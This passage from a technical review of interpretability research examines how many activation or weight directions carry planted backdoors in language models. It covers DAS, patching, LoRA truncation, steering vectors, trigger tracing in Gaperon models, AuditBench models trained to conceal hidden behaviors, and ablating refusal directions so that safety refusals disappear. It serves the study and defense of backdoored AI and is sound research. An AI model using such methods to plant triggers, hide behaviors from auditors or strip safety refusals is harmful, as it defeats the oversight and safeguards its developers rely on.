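The measurements agree with the theory. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained DAS at ranks from 2 to 64 at the last layer's output, and nearly every combination that exceeded whole-state patching at rank one still did at the higher ranks.

A rising curve would be more informative, and the capital-city backdoor described at the start could produce one because its two competing replies differ from prompt to prompt. If one dimension failed on new cities and five succeeded, that would be evidence that more than one direction is needed at that site. Near the output, however, these directions might only represent city names, while at an earlier layer a single direction might carry the decision to agree.

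### New prompts, new triggers and a clean model

A single direction in a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and the full rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million. Tanyel and Ayvaz usually had 400 training pairs or fewer. With so few pairs to fit so many numbers, DAS can easily learn peculiarities of the training pairs, so the experimenter should test it on prompts that were not used in training.

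Testing on new prompts exposes this kind of overfitting, but it does not remove an excess that all prompts share. When the task was to complete a sentence with one of two names, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded whole-state patching in all 13 cases on test sentences with new templates. In factual recall, it did so on new prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where an excess was clearly possible. On some other tasks, changing the template or grammatical construction made the excess disappear, so the test set should differ from the training set in more than the names. Mueller and colleagues' private test data for the name task contain names and objects absent from the public data, which tests one kind of generalization.

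For a backdoor, the experimenter can also vary the trigger. If the trigger is a made-up word, there is little to vary except its position in the prompt. A trigger with a meaning, such as a statement of the current year, can be worded in many ways, and the experimenter can hold out some wordings that also activate the backdoor. Copying the learned subspace from a prompt with a held-out wording should start the behavior, while copying it from a prompt with a harmless phrase of the same length should not. If both do, the subspace probably responds to any unusual phrase.

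Another control is to train DAS with the same prompt pairs on a copy of the model that never had the backdoor. This control is useful because DAS can find causal effects even in an untrained model with random weights, as it did in CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark cited by Tanyel and Ayvaz. The trigger phrase still changes the clean model's activations, so DAS may find a direction in them that makes the phrase produce the planted reply. If DAS needs no more dimensions in the clean model than in the backdoored one, its success in the backdoored model is little evidence of what fine-tuning added.

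CausalGym addresses a similar concern by subtracting each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. Before the subtraction, DAS typically had two to three times the effect of whole-state patching. After it, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, DAS was ahead of whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes. Much of DAS's advantage therefore came from its ability to produce whatever output it was trained on.

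The result of DAS can also depend on the random starting point. In the Alpaca experiment, Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and reported the best run, because a poor score may only mean that gradient descent got stuck. Reporting the best run is reasonable for an upper bound on the rank, since one working subspace is enough. However, the experimenter needs to choose the best run on one set of prompts and score it on another.

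### Nonlinear maps

So far, the map that produces the new coordinates has been a rotation. A more flexible map, such as an invertible neural network, could find variables that the model stores along curves instead of straight lines. But Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that matching a network to a causal hypothesis becomes meaningless if the map is unrestricted.

Some invertible maps would make the count useless. Suppose a map gives each recorded activation two labels, one for whether the trigger is present and one for which prompt it came from. Changing only the first label and then applying the inverse map turns a prompt's clean activation into its triggered activation. This is whole-state patching, but it counts as swapping a single coordinate. The count would therefore be one wherever whole-state patching works, regardless of how the model carries out the behavior.

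Less extreme maps also change the unit of measurement. If a variable moves the activation around a circle, a nonlinear map can describe its position with one number, the angle, whereas a linear subspace needs two dimensions to contain the circle. Both counts are correct, but only the linear one can be compared with the number of directions in a spectrum or an ablation experiment. A DAS count should therefore be reported with the kinds of maps the search allowed. Restricting the search to rotations keeps the unit the same, but it does not prevent the excess over whole-state patching, which occurs even with one learned direction.

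## Counting in the weight update instead of the activations

All the counts so far come from activations. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so researchers have also counted directions in that change, called the update. They either simplify a finished update until the behavior disappears or train a new, much smaller one that produces the same behavior.

### Truncating the update

For one weight matrix, the update is ΔW = W_tuned − W_base. Its singular value decomposition is a sum of rank-one pieces:

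ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix receives an activation a, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ to the output. This contribution is always along u₁, and its size depends on a's component along v₁. Truncation to rank k keeps the k pieces with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. The experimenter truncates every updated matrix this way and looks for the smallest k that preserves the behavior.

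As with activation spectra, the largest pieces don't necessarily matter most. For example, if σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 2, but on triggered prompts v₁ᵀa is 0.01 and v₂ᵀa is 1, the first piece adds a vector of length 0.1 and the second adds one of length 2. Truncating to rank one would still keep the first piece and drop the second.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, truncated a backdoored rank-8 LoRA adapter, the set of low-rank weight updates that LoRA trains. The backdoor comes from Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if the prompt contains a female name and in English otherwise. The training set had 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name. Three models trained this way answered in French on an average of 95.5% of prompts with female names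 and on none of the others.

Feng and colleagues used one such model, whose adapter changes only the attention matrices. They measured how often it answered in French, and also a log-probability gap:

gap = (average of log P(French answer) − log P(English answer) on female-name questions) − (the same average on male-name questions)

One direction per matrix was enough to keep nearly all the French answers, but preserving the gap took about three. The gap can change considerably before the answers do, as the log odds can in a patching experiment. In the three models that Dubiński and colleagues trained, the gap ranged from 35.3 to 49.5, although French answers were very common in all of them.

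The count of three comes from a single adapter. Feng and colleagues also used the model as a teacher, training other models to imitate its predictions on number sequences that contain no names and no French. These students learned the backdoor best when their adapters had ranks of 3 to 8, and less well at ranks 1 and 2. This seems to support a count of three, but Feng and colleagues say that with only one teacher, they cannot tell whether the best student rank depends on the number of directions the backdoor needs or on the rank of the teacher's adapter.

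### Missing directions or a weaker update

Truncation also makes the update smaller, so the behavior may disappear because the remaining directions are too weak. To check this, Feng and colleagues scaled some truncated updates back up to the size of the full update. They tested preferences, which are not conditional behaviors. Some student models learned to name the owl as their favorite animal from number sequences written by a model with that preference. Others learned to favor Catholicism from a Catholicism-favoring model's ordinary answers, after filters had removed references to Catholicism.

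The table shows how often each student expressed the preference, in percent. The participation ratio is calculated from the update's singular values. Each row is one training run, and a dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Student | Participation ratio | Full update | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 8 | Top 1, rescaled | Top 2, rescaled | Top 8, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
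| Owl, LoRA rank 32 | 16.7 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 98 | – | – | – |
| Owl, LoRA rank 256 | 78.8 | 96 | 28 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 98 |
| Owl, all weights trained | 1,938.1 | 86 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 52 | 77 | 86 |
| Catholicism, LoRA rank 8 | 2.0 | 54 | 8 | 29 | 54 | – | – | – |
| Catholicism, LoRA rank 256 | 9.0 | 26 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 13 | 29 | 42 |

For the rank-256 owl student, the top direction in each matrix preserved little of the preference at its trained size but all of it after rescaling. The count therefore depends on whether the experimenter rescales. However, rescaling makes the remaining directions stronger than training did. In the last row, the top eight directions produced the preference more often than the full update did (42% versus 26%).

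The spread of the singular values is also a poor guide to the number of directions needed. The rank-32 owl student has a participation ratio of 16.7, but one direction per matrix was almost enough. The rank-8 Catholicism student has a ratio of 2.0, yet two directions preserved only about half of its preference.

### Rank-one truncation on AuditBench

If an update contains more than one behavior, truncation may preserve one and weaken another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models that could be used to test this. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users or being secretly loyal to a country, and was further trained not to admit the behavior when asked. Some models learned their behavior from synthetic documents and others from demonstrations. According to the accompanying post, the document-trained models admitted their behavior on more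 than half of the test prompts before the further training. The most effective version of that training brought admissions below 2%.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reduces every weight difference in these models to its top singular direction. This made the behavior of document-trained models substantially easier to identify than earlier auditing methods did, but results for models trained on demonstrations stayed close to the baseline.

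In the document-trained models, one direction per matrix kept enough of the behavior to reveal it, and truncation apparently removed much of the concealment. Training need not store the behavior and the concealment in different directions, and concealment might need a stronger update than the behavior does. The result therefore doesn't show that the top direction holds the behavior and the weaker ones hold the concealment.

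The poor results for the other models are also hard to interpret. Truncation may have destroyed the behavior or left the concealment in place, or the models may be unable to describe a behavior they learned only from examples. Identifying a behavior also does not show how often it appears or whether it still depends on the condition that originally triggered it.

### One direction per matrix is many directions

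In these experiments, "rank one" means one direction in each of many matrices. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, measured how much the directions differ. They planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B with rank-8 adapters, each of which changes 168 matrices. For each matrix, they compared the adapter's output with and without the trigger and removed the top singular direction of the differences. This reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0.0%.

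They then tried one shared direction for all matrices with the same output size. The attack success rate fell only to 24.2%, or to 9.6% when they matched the size of the change. The shared directions had an average cosine of at most 0.14 with the matrices' own directions, so they missed at least 98% of the squared trigger difference.

This model has two output matrices in each of its 24 layers, so a rank-one update to every matrix can write to the residual stream along 48 different directions. The updates to the other matrices change what attention and the MLP compute, which can move the residual stream along even more directions. For the same reason, the rank of a LoRA update does not limit the number of dimensions in the trigger difference. Fu and Gao prove that the adapter's contribution to the trigger difference at one matrix has at most r dimensions, where r is the adapter's rank. But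 the residual stream sums many such contributions, and the original weights also act on the changed activations.

The directions that Fu and Gao removed are not specific to the trigger either. When they replaced the trigger with polite phrases such as ", thank you", removing the directions they found stopped the backdoor just as completely. The median cosine between these directions and the main output direction of the adapter's matrix B was about 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the directions found with the real triggers. Almost any added phrase seems to reveal the direction in which the adapter writes most strongly, and removing that direction disables much of the adapter.

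Some of the backdoor remained after the removal. When Fu and Gao fine-tuned the repaired models on five poisoned examples, the attack success rate was back above 90% after one pass. The clean base model was at 0% after one pass over the same examples and reached 100% after two. So one direction per matrix was necessary for the behavior to appear, but the other directions still contained something that made it easier to relearn.

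Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used many more directions to stop backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. They took the top 20 output directions from the weight difference of each of the two output matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. While the model ran, they removed a direction from the activations whenever the activations aligned with it unusually strongly. This reduced the attack success rate to 0% in 9 of 13 models. The leading directions of the update can therefore be useful for defense, but this result does not establish how few would have been enough.

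### Training one vector instead of an adapter

Truncation can only keep pieces of the update that training happened to produce. An experimenter can also start again from the base model and train the smallest change that produces the behavior. One option is a rank-one LoRA in a single matrix, which adds a varying multiple of one vector. A still smaller change is to add the same vector s on every prompt:

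h ← h + s

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, suspected that fine-tuning often does little more than this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model has to infer something that no single training example states. In one, the model learned to choose the risky option in a series of scenarios, and they tested whether it described itself as risk-seeking. In another, it learned the distances from "City 12345" to known cities and had to name the hidden city. In a third, a codename stood for a hidden mathematical function.

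They first trained an adapter in a single layer and examined the vectors it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated text about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. They then trained a single vector from scratch for each task, and it did at least as well as the adapters on the tests. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the codename, so their choice of position supplied a condition.

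The surprising case was a backdoor task, in which the model had to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. Wang, Engels and colleagues added one trained vector to the output of an MLP at the last token before the answer, on both triggered and clean prompts. They scored a choice as correct if the model's most likely next token was the right option. Both the vector and LoRA reached about 100% accuracy on new scenarios of the same kind as the training data.

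A second test in the task measured whether the model could report that it had a backdoor. Both methods failed it, scoring below the original model. The vector therefore reproduced the conditional choices but not the self-report.

### How a constant vector can produce a conditional behavior

A constant vector can have a different effect on different prompts because later layers combine it with the rest of the prompt. In an attention head, the last token's query determines how much it attends to each earlier token j. Leaving out normalization, adding s to the activation changes the attention score of token j by

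(W_Q s)ᵀk_j / √d_head

where W_Q is the matrix that produces queries, k_j is the key of token j, and d_head is the length of a key. If W_Q s points along the trigger's key, the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger.

Suppose the last token normally spreads its attention equally over ten tokens, and the vector raises the trigger's attention score by 5. The trigger then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94% of the attention instead of 10%. If the information that attention copies from the trigger favors the risky option, the model chooses it. On a clean prompt, no token has a matching key, so the same vector has little effect.

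Wang, Engels and colleagues propose this explanation and give preliminary evidence for it. When they replaced the last token's queries in every layer of the steered model with those of the base model, the trigger no longer worked.

The vector s is the same on every prompt, so it carries no information about the trigger and cancels out of the trigger difference at the site where the experimenter adds it. Patching from a triggered run into a clean one at this site would copy nothing that training added, because both runs already contain s. But ablating the direction of s in a triggered run would probably stop the backdoor. The experimenter would then report a necessity rank of one at this site for a direction that is equally active with and without the trigger.

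Truncation also gave about three directions per matrix for the French backdoor, but one vector at one layer can produce at least a version of it. Besides training adapters, Dubiński and colleagues added one trained vector to Qwen3.5-9B at layer 10, at the last token of the prompt. A student trained on number sequences from this steered model answered in French on up to 17.0% of questions with a trained female name, and never on questions with a male name or no name, so the steered model must have had at least some of the conditional behavior.

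### Recovering self-awareness with one vector

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how small interventions affect a model's ability to describe its own trained behavior. They trained models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to get a user to say a target word ("ring" or "spring") without revealing the aim. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?". The trained behaviors had no trigger, so the results are not about backdoors.

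The table gives the share of answers that showed self-awareness. The extracted vector is the first principal component of the changes that an adapter made to the activations. The optimized vector was trained separately on the desired answers.

| Intervention | Financial risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one matrix in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
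| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Optimized vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that one vector captures the full effect, but they compare the vectors with the rank-1 adapter, which can only add multiples of one vector to the output of its matrix. The extracted vector's good results therefore mainly show that the multiple does not have to vary much from token to token. The comparison with the rank-32 adapter is more demanding. The optimized vector did at least as well as that adapter on risk and code, but worse on both word games.

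### What a small solution leaves open

A small trained solution proves that a small change is enough to produce the behavior in the base model, but the fine-tuned model may produce it in another way. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained vectors for the same function task from different random starting points, and the vectors often pointed in quite different directions. At most a few of them can match the direction that a particular fine-tuned model uses, if it uses a single direction.

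Two solutions can also perform similarly on the usual test but differently on other inputs. Dubiński and colleagues compared a trained vector with a fine-tuned model on predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, which is an ability rather than a conditional behavior. When the inputs were whole numbers, the vector explained 39% of the variance in the outputs and the fine-tuned model 38%. When 0.5 was added to every input, the vector explained 11% and the fine-tuned model 29%.

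For a backdoor, testing on held-out triggers could reveal the same kind of difference, as it can with DAS. To test whether the fine-tuned model uses the trained vector's direction, the experimenter has to ablate or patch that direction in the fine-tuned model.

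## How the count depends on layer and token position

Each ablation or patching test targets a particular layer and token position, and the same backdoor can need a different number of directions from one to another. The number can change because the model turns the words of the trigger into a signal that the trigger is present, then turns that signal into a reply.

### From the trigger's words to the reply

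Some of the most detailed tracing of planted triggers comes from work on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Its developers planted two harmless three-word Latin triggers. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. The developers planted both during pretraining instead of fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned backdoor may use other layers.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the effect of the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They put the nine-token trigger at the end of each prompt. They replaced its embeddings with random noise, so that the model continued in English, and then restored activations from an undisturbed run at one site at a time. Restoring all nine trigger positions brought back about 100% of the preference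 for French from the first layer on. When they restored only the last position, most of the recovery appeared between layers 3 and 7.

In those layers, attention copies information about the earlier trigger tokens to the last trigger token. No single attention head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The order of the three words mattered little, since the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four other orders and 70% of the time when fully reversed. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then adds the words' contributions at the last position. If so, a spectrum could show one direction there even though it combines three separate contributions, because those contributions always occur together. Prompts with only one or two of the words could separate the contributions.

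The signal stays at the last token position from layer 8 to layer 30. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish French from English labeled this position as English in most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting that position at any layer stopped the switch to French, though it also harmed the model's other abilities. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels along directions perpendicular to the one for ordinary French. The evidence for this is weaker because their estimate of the French direction was unstable in layers 16 to 29. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

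The layer and token position determine what the count measures. At the trigger's tokens in the first layers, it mostly reflects the trigger's text, and pooling nine different tokens can give up to nine directions for a single trigger. At the last prompt token in the middle layers, it measures the signal that the model carries forward, which is usually what the experimenter wants to know. In layers near the output, it reflects the reply.

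### Where researchers have located planted triggers

Measuring at the trigger's own tokens is difficult because a clean prompt has no matching positions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) replaced each trigger with ten made-up Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens per word as the trigger. They patched activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one. In Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the trigger information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

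They also ranked attention heads by their contribution to the language switch, and separately by their contribution when the prompt is already in the target language. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads. Some directions counted in late layers may therefore be part of the model's ordinary ability to write French or German, and removing them could damage that ability.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the same triggers. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and searched each for features active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three locations had features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But adding an attention or MLP feature made at most 2% of clean prompts continue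 in French, compared with 89% for the best residual-stream feature. Removing a group of residual-stream features reduced French continuations on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

After the last layer, the features most associated with the French trigger mainly promoted common French words, and removing them did not reduce the rate of switching to French, which went from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice the model has already made. A count of directions that distinguish triggered prompts would include these traces.

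The German trigger shows that failing to find a sufficient direction is weak evidence that none exists. In the layer-by-layer runs, adding a feature never made more than 1% of clean prompts continue in German. But when the researchers trained the autoencoder on text without the triggers, adding one residual-stream feature at layer 15 made 93% of clean prompts continue in German.

Other studies disagree about which layers are involved. In 2023 Lamparth and Reuel traced planted backdoors mainly to the MLPs of early layers. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B in 2025 and found changes in attention in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that comparing two models mixes the trigger's path with everything else that poisoning changed.

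### Complete and partial cuts

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a precise condition for a site to capture a whole effect. A complete cut is a site through which all of the input's influence on the output passes. Whole-state patching there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. There are two kinds:

- all token positions of one layer, if the two prompts have the same length and their positions match
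- the last layer's output at the last token

Inserting a trigger changes the prompt's length, so the first kind requires a stand-in phrase with as many tokens as the trigger. Both kinds are complete only for the next token. If the model goes on writing, each new token adds a position where the lower layers still receive information from the unpatched prompt, so capturing a whole reply requires patching those positions too.

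A partial cut covers only part of a layer, such as a single token position, so some of the input's influence bypasses it. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's film-review example, patching either the adjective or the verb at layer 2 changed the answer about half as much as patching the whole layer, because later layers still received the other word's activations from the original run. In later layers, the information moved to the last word.

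A low count can mislead when the patched position carries only part of the effect. Suppose a trigger raises the log odds of the planted reply by 10. At an early layer, patching the whole state at the last prompt token raises them by only 3, because attention has not yet moved the rest of the signal there. One direction recovers 95% of that 3, so the count is one, although that direction accounts for less than a third of the full effect. At a later layer, patching the same position raises the log odds by the full 10, and recovering 95% of that takes four directions. The early count is lower because it leaves out the signal still held at other positions.

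Patching a partial cut can also have a larger effect than replacing the whole prompt. In Pythia-410m, a small pretrained model without a backdoor, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the entire activations at the adjective and the verb in the same kind of sentiment task. This produced 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. No training was involved, so the excess must come from mixing activations from two runs. To first order, the layer's other positions must have an effect of about −20%. (Of the seven models tested, only this one exceeded 100%.)

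At layer 14 of Pythia-410m, a subspace that produces 95% of the total effect recovers only 79% of the effect that the whole state transfers at the two positions. This is another reason to set the threshold for a count relative to the whole-state effect at the same site.

With a complete cut, copying enough of the state succeeds at every layer, so success does not show how far the model's computation has progressed. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and ran DAS on all positions of each layer. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. Between layers 4 and 11, the partial sums fit some of the inputs, and at layer 11 they could find only the total. But the hypothesis that the subspace holds the total scored perfectly at every layer, because the total determines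 the answer.

A variable for "the planted reply will appear" could pass at every layer for the same reason. If the trigger has three words, the experimenter can test a separate variable for each word. The base prompt contains the first two words, and the source prompt contains only the third. Copying the third word's variable from the source to the base should start the behavior in layers where the model still represents the words separately, but not in layers where it has combined them.

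### One layer, a band of layers or all of them

An experimenter who wants to remove a behavior also has to choose how many layers to change. After an ablation at one layer, later layers can restore what it removed. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34, which leaves in place what layers 1 to 11 have written. Changing every layer avoids both problems but risks more damage.

Kim and colleagues compared three ranges of layers in Gemma-3-4B-IT, which has 34 layers, using the insult backdoor with the word trigger. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence, which measures how much the edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts, averaged over tokens.

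| Edited layers | Directions removed | Planted reply, triggered prompts | Planted reply, clean prompts | Capability loss | Rise in harmful responses | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 23 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.21% | 5.8 points | 0.05 |
| 1–22 | 22 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.45% | 2.5 points | 0.21 |
| 1–34 | 34 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.05% | 2.1 points | 0.22 |

The range 12–34 leaves slightly more of the behavior, but the behavior is just as frequent on clean prompts, so the trigger no longer seems to have any effect. The ranges differ mainly in their side effects. Including the early layers reduced capability much more and changed ordinary answers about four times as much, though it increased harmful responses less. The extra damage probably occurs because the trigger shifts the average activation only weakly in early layers, so the directions estimated there contain more that is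 unrelated to the trigger.

Removal worked without changing layers 1 to 11, so any information those layers add about the trigger is not enough on its own to produce the insult. This fits the earlier finding that the directions largely encode the words of the reply.

The comparison does not show how few layers would have been enough. Both of the shorter ranges include layers 12 to 22, so editing just those eleven layers might also have worked. Kim and colleagues report single-layer ablation only for ordinary refusal, and much of that behavior remained. Results for refusal also depend on how wide the band of layers is.

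### Counting one direction per layer

Kim and colleagues attribute a single direction to a backdoor, but this is one direction per layer, so the count is one within a layer and 23 across layers.

The 23 vectors could all carry the same yes-or-no signal in different forms. If each layer needs only one direction, the signal occupies one dimension at each layer. The size of the edit should still be counted as 23, because each vector may also remove something else that the model needs. The whole network would share a single direction only if the vectors were also nearly parallel.

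The experimenter can check this by stacking the n unit vectors as rows of a matrix and computing its singular values. If every pair of vectors has the same cosine c, the largest squared singular value is 1 + (n − 1)c, and the total is n. The stable rank is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

For 23 layers, this gives:

| Cosine between any two layers' vectors | Stable rank | Directions for 95% of the total |
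|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 21 |
| 0 | 23 | 22 |

Kim and colleagues compare their backdoor directions with refusal directions in the same layer, but not with one another across layers. A more direct test of whether layers share a direction is to remove a single direction everywhere. This suppressed most refusals in the 2024 refusal experiments, but removing the shared directions that Fu and Gao tried across an adapter's matrices left 24.2% of the backdoor.

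The same question arises for token positions. For a site with 50 positions and 4,096 dimensions at each, the stacked activation has 204,800 entries. Ablating the same direction at every position removes a 50-dimensional subspace of the stacked space, even though a single vector of 4,096 numbers describes it. Researchers who report a count should state whether the positions share a direction or each have their own.

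### Which token to measure

An experimenter can estimate a direction at one site and remove it at another. Kim and colleagues estimated the directions for the insult backdoor at different tokens, then removed them with the same weight edit, which acts on every token. They left out the protection for refusal in this test. The table shows how often the insult remained.

| Tokens used to estimate the directions | Gemma | Qwen |
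|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 100% | 9.0% |
| First response token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Average of these two | 100% | 30.5% |
| Average over the whole response | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model expresses the backdoor throughout the response instead of at a single position. That describes Gemma well, but in Qwen the directions from the last prompt token alone removed most of the behavior.

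Averaging the two tokens worked worse in Qwen than using either one. This can happen if the two positions use different directions. For example, suppose the trigger moves one position by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1). Their average points along the diagonal, and ablating the diagonal leaves (0.5, −0.5) at the first position, so half of the original component remains. The average is a single vector, so it cannot show that there are two directions. Keeping each position's trigger difference as a separate row of the difference matrix would show both.

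The role of the last prompt token also depends on where the trigger is. In the Gaperon experiments, the last prompt token is the trigger's own last token, so a count there in the first layers partly describes the token itself. Kim and colleagues inserted "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt, so the model usually has to move information about the trigger from earlier tokens to the last one.

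Averaging over the response also picks up the difference between the texts that the model writes with and without the trigger, as noted earlier. Let h(x, y) be the average activation over a response y that follows prompt x. If the model answers x with y and the triggered prompt x′ with y′, the difference splits into two parts:

h(x′, y′) − h(x, y) = [h(x′, y) − h(x, y)] + [h(x′, y′) − h(x′, y)]

The first bracket is the effect of the trigger on the same response text, and the second is the effect of changing the text. For a planted refusal, the second bracket contains much of what distinguishes any refusal from any answer, so the whole difference largely measures refusal. Kim and colleagues place the same response after both prompts, which makes y′ equal to y and removes the second bracket.

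Kim and colleagues' paper gives the overlap in Qwen as both 0.73, the figure mentioned earlier, and 0.86, so it is hard to tell how well this fix separates the backdoor from refusal. The fix also makes the model process an ordinary answer that it would rarely write itself after the trigger, so the direction may miss activity that appears only while the model is refusing.

For the insult, Kim and colleagues kept the original contrast, so those directions partly reflect the presence of the text "You are stupid!" in the response. The measured signal was two to four orders of magnitude stronger for the insult than for the planted refusal. Some of that gap probably comes from the different contrasts rather than the backdoors.

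### Reporting a map of counts

The count varies so much between layers and token positions that a map is more informative than a single number. For each layer and position, the experimenter reports the whole-state effect as a share of the total effect, and the number of directions needed to recover a stated share of the whole-state effect. The table shows part of such a map, with invented numbers.

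| Layer | Position | Whole-state effect | Directions for 95% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All trigger tokens | 100% | 6 |
| 2 | Last prompt token | 4% | – |
| 6 | Last prompt token | 55% | 1 |
| 12 | Last prompt token | 98% | 3 |
| Last | Last prompt token | 100% | 1 |

An experimenter who reported a single count could give one, three or six. The six directions at layer 2 may mostly reflect the trigger's words. The single direction at layer 6 covers only about half of the effect, and the count at the last layer may be one only because the measure compares two replies. Three is the best estimate of how many directions carry the signal between reading the trigger and writing the reply. The second row has no count because almost none of the signal passes through that site.

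A small whole-state effect can also mean that a position matters only in combination with another. Tanyel and Ayvaz check for this by patching each position together with one other region of the same layer and measuring how much the position adds. The check rarely changed the result in their six small models.

The search should be equally thorough at every layer and token position, or differences between them will partly reflect search effort. When Antoun and colleagues tried many autoencoder settings at layer 15, the best feature made 89% of clean prompts continue in French. In their layer-by-layer runs, the highest rate was 54%, at layer 22.

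## How the count depends on the threshold for leftover behavior

Even at a fixed site, removing more directions usually weakens a behavior by degrees, with no single point at which it stops. Let L(k) be the leftover behavior after the experimenter removes k directions. For a threshold τ, the count is

k(τ) = the smallest k with L(k) ≤ τ

The experiment produces the curve L(k), and the experimenter converts it to a count by choosing a threshold τ. If the curve drops steeply, most thresholds give the same count, but if it drops gradually, the count can vary widely with τ. A variance cut-off requires a similar choice. When Nakamura lowered the cut-off from 95% to 80% of the variance, the average spectral counts for Llama and Gemma in the middle layers fell to one.

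### A sweep over refusal

Nakamura's ablation experiments on safety refusal include both kinds of curve. The directions come from comparing each safety-trained model with its base version on 200 harmful requests. A chat model normally receives a request inside a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, while a base model receives plain text. Subtracting activations produced by these different inputs would mix the effect of training with the effect of the markers, so Nakamura gave both models the same template. This reduced the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the squared difference by a factor of 3.9 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2.0 in Gemma-2-9B-it and 2.2 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

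Nakamura then removed the top k singular directions in layers from 45% to 70% of the way through the model, and tested the models on 100 new harmful requests. A response counted as a refusal if it contained any of 15 keywords. Before ablation, Llama refused 97% of the requests, Qwen 96% and Gemma 99%. The table gives the refusal rates after ablation, with a 95% confidence interval for Llama and a control that removed k random directions.

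| k | Llama | 95% interval | Llama, random directions | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 77–91% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 71–87% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 85–96% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 56–75% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 6–17% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 1–8% | 95% | 1% |

In Gemma, removing one direction reduced refusals to 1% or less. These curves give the following counts:

| Threshold | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
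|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| 1% | none up to 50 | 20 | 1 |

The threshold can change which model appears to need more directions. At 90%, Qwen needs more than Llama, although the two differ by only seven refusals at k = 1. At 50%, Llama needs four times as many as Qwen. Nakamura summarizes the Qwen result as about ten directions without stating a threshold. That number fits any threshold from 6% to just under 24%, but a stricter threshold would give 20.

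The counts are also coarse because the sweep skipped most values of k. Qwen's refusals may have fallen below 50% at k = 4, and below 5% anywhere from k = 11 to k = 20. Reporting the counts as ranges would be more accurate.

All these numbers are upper bounds, since other directions might work better than the ones Nakamura removed. Using the same template for both models corrects the count but does not isolate refusal. In Llama, the top singular direction had a cosine of only 0.34 with the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, because most of that direction reflects a change that safety training makes on both kinds of request. A second correction, subtracting the average change on harmless requests, raised the cosine to 0.77 in Llama and from 0.18 to 0.50 in Qwen. The sweep did not use this correction.

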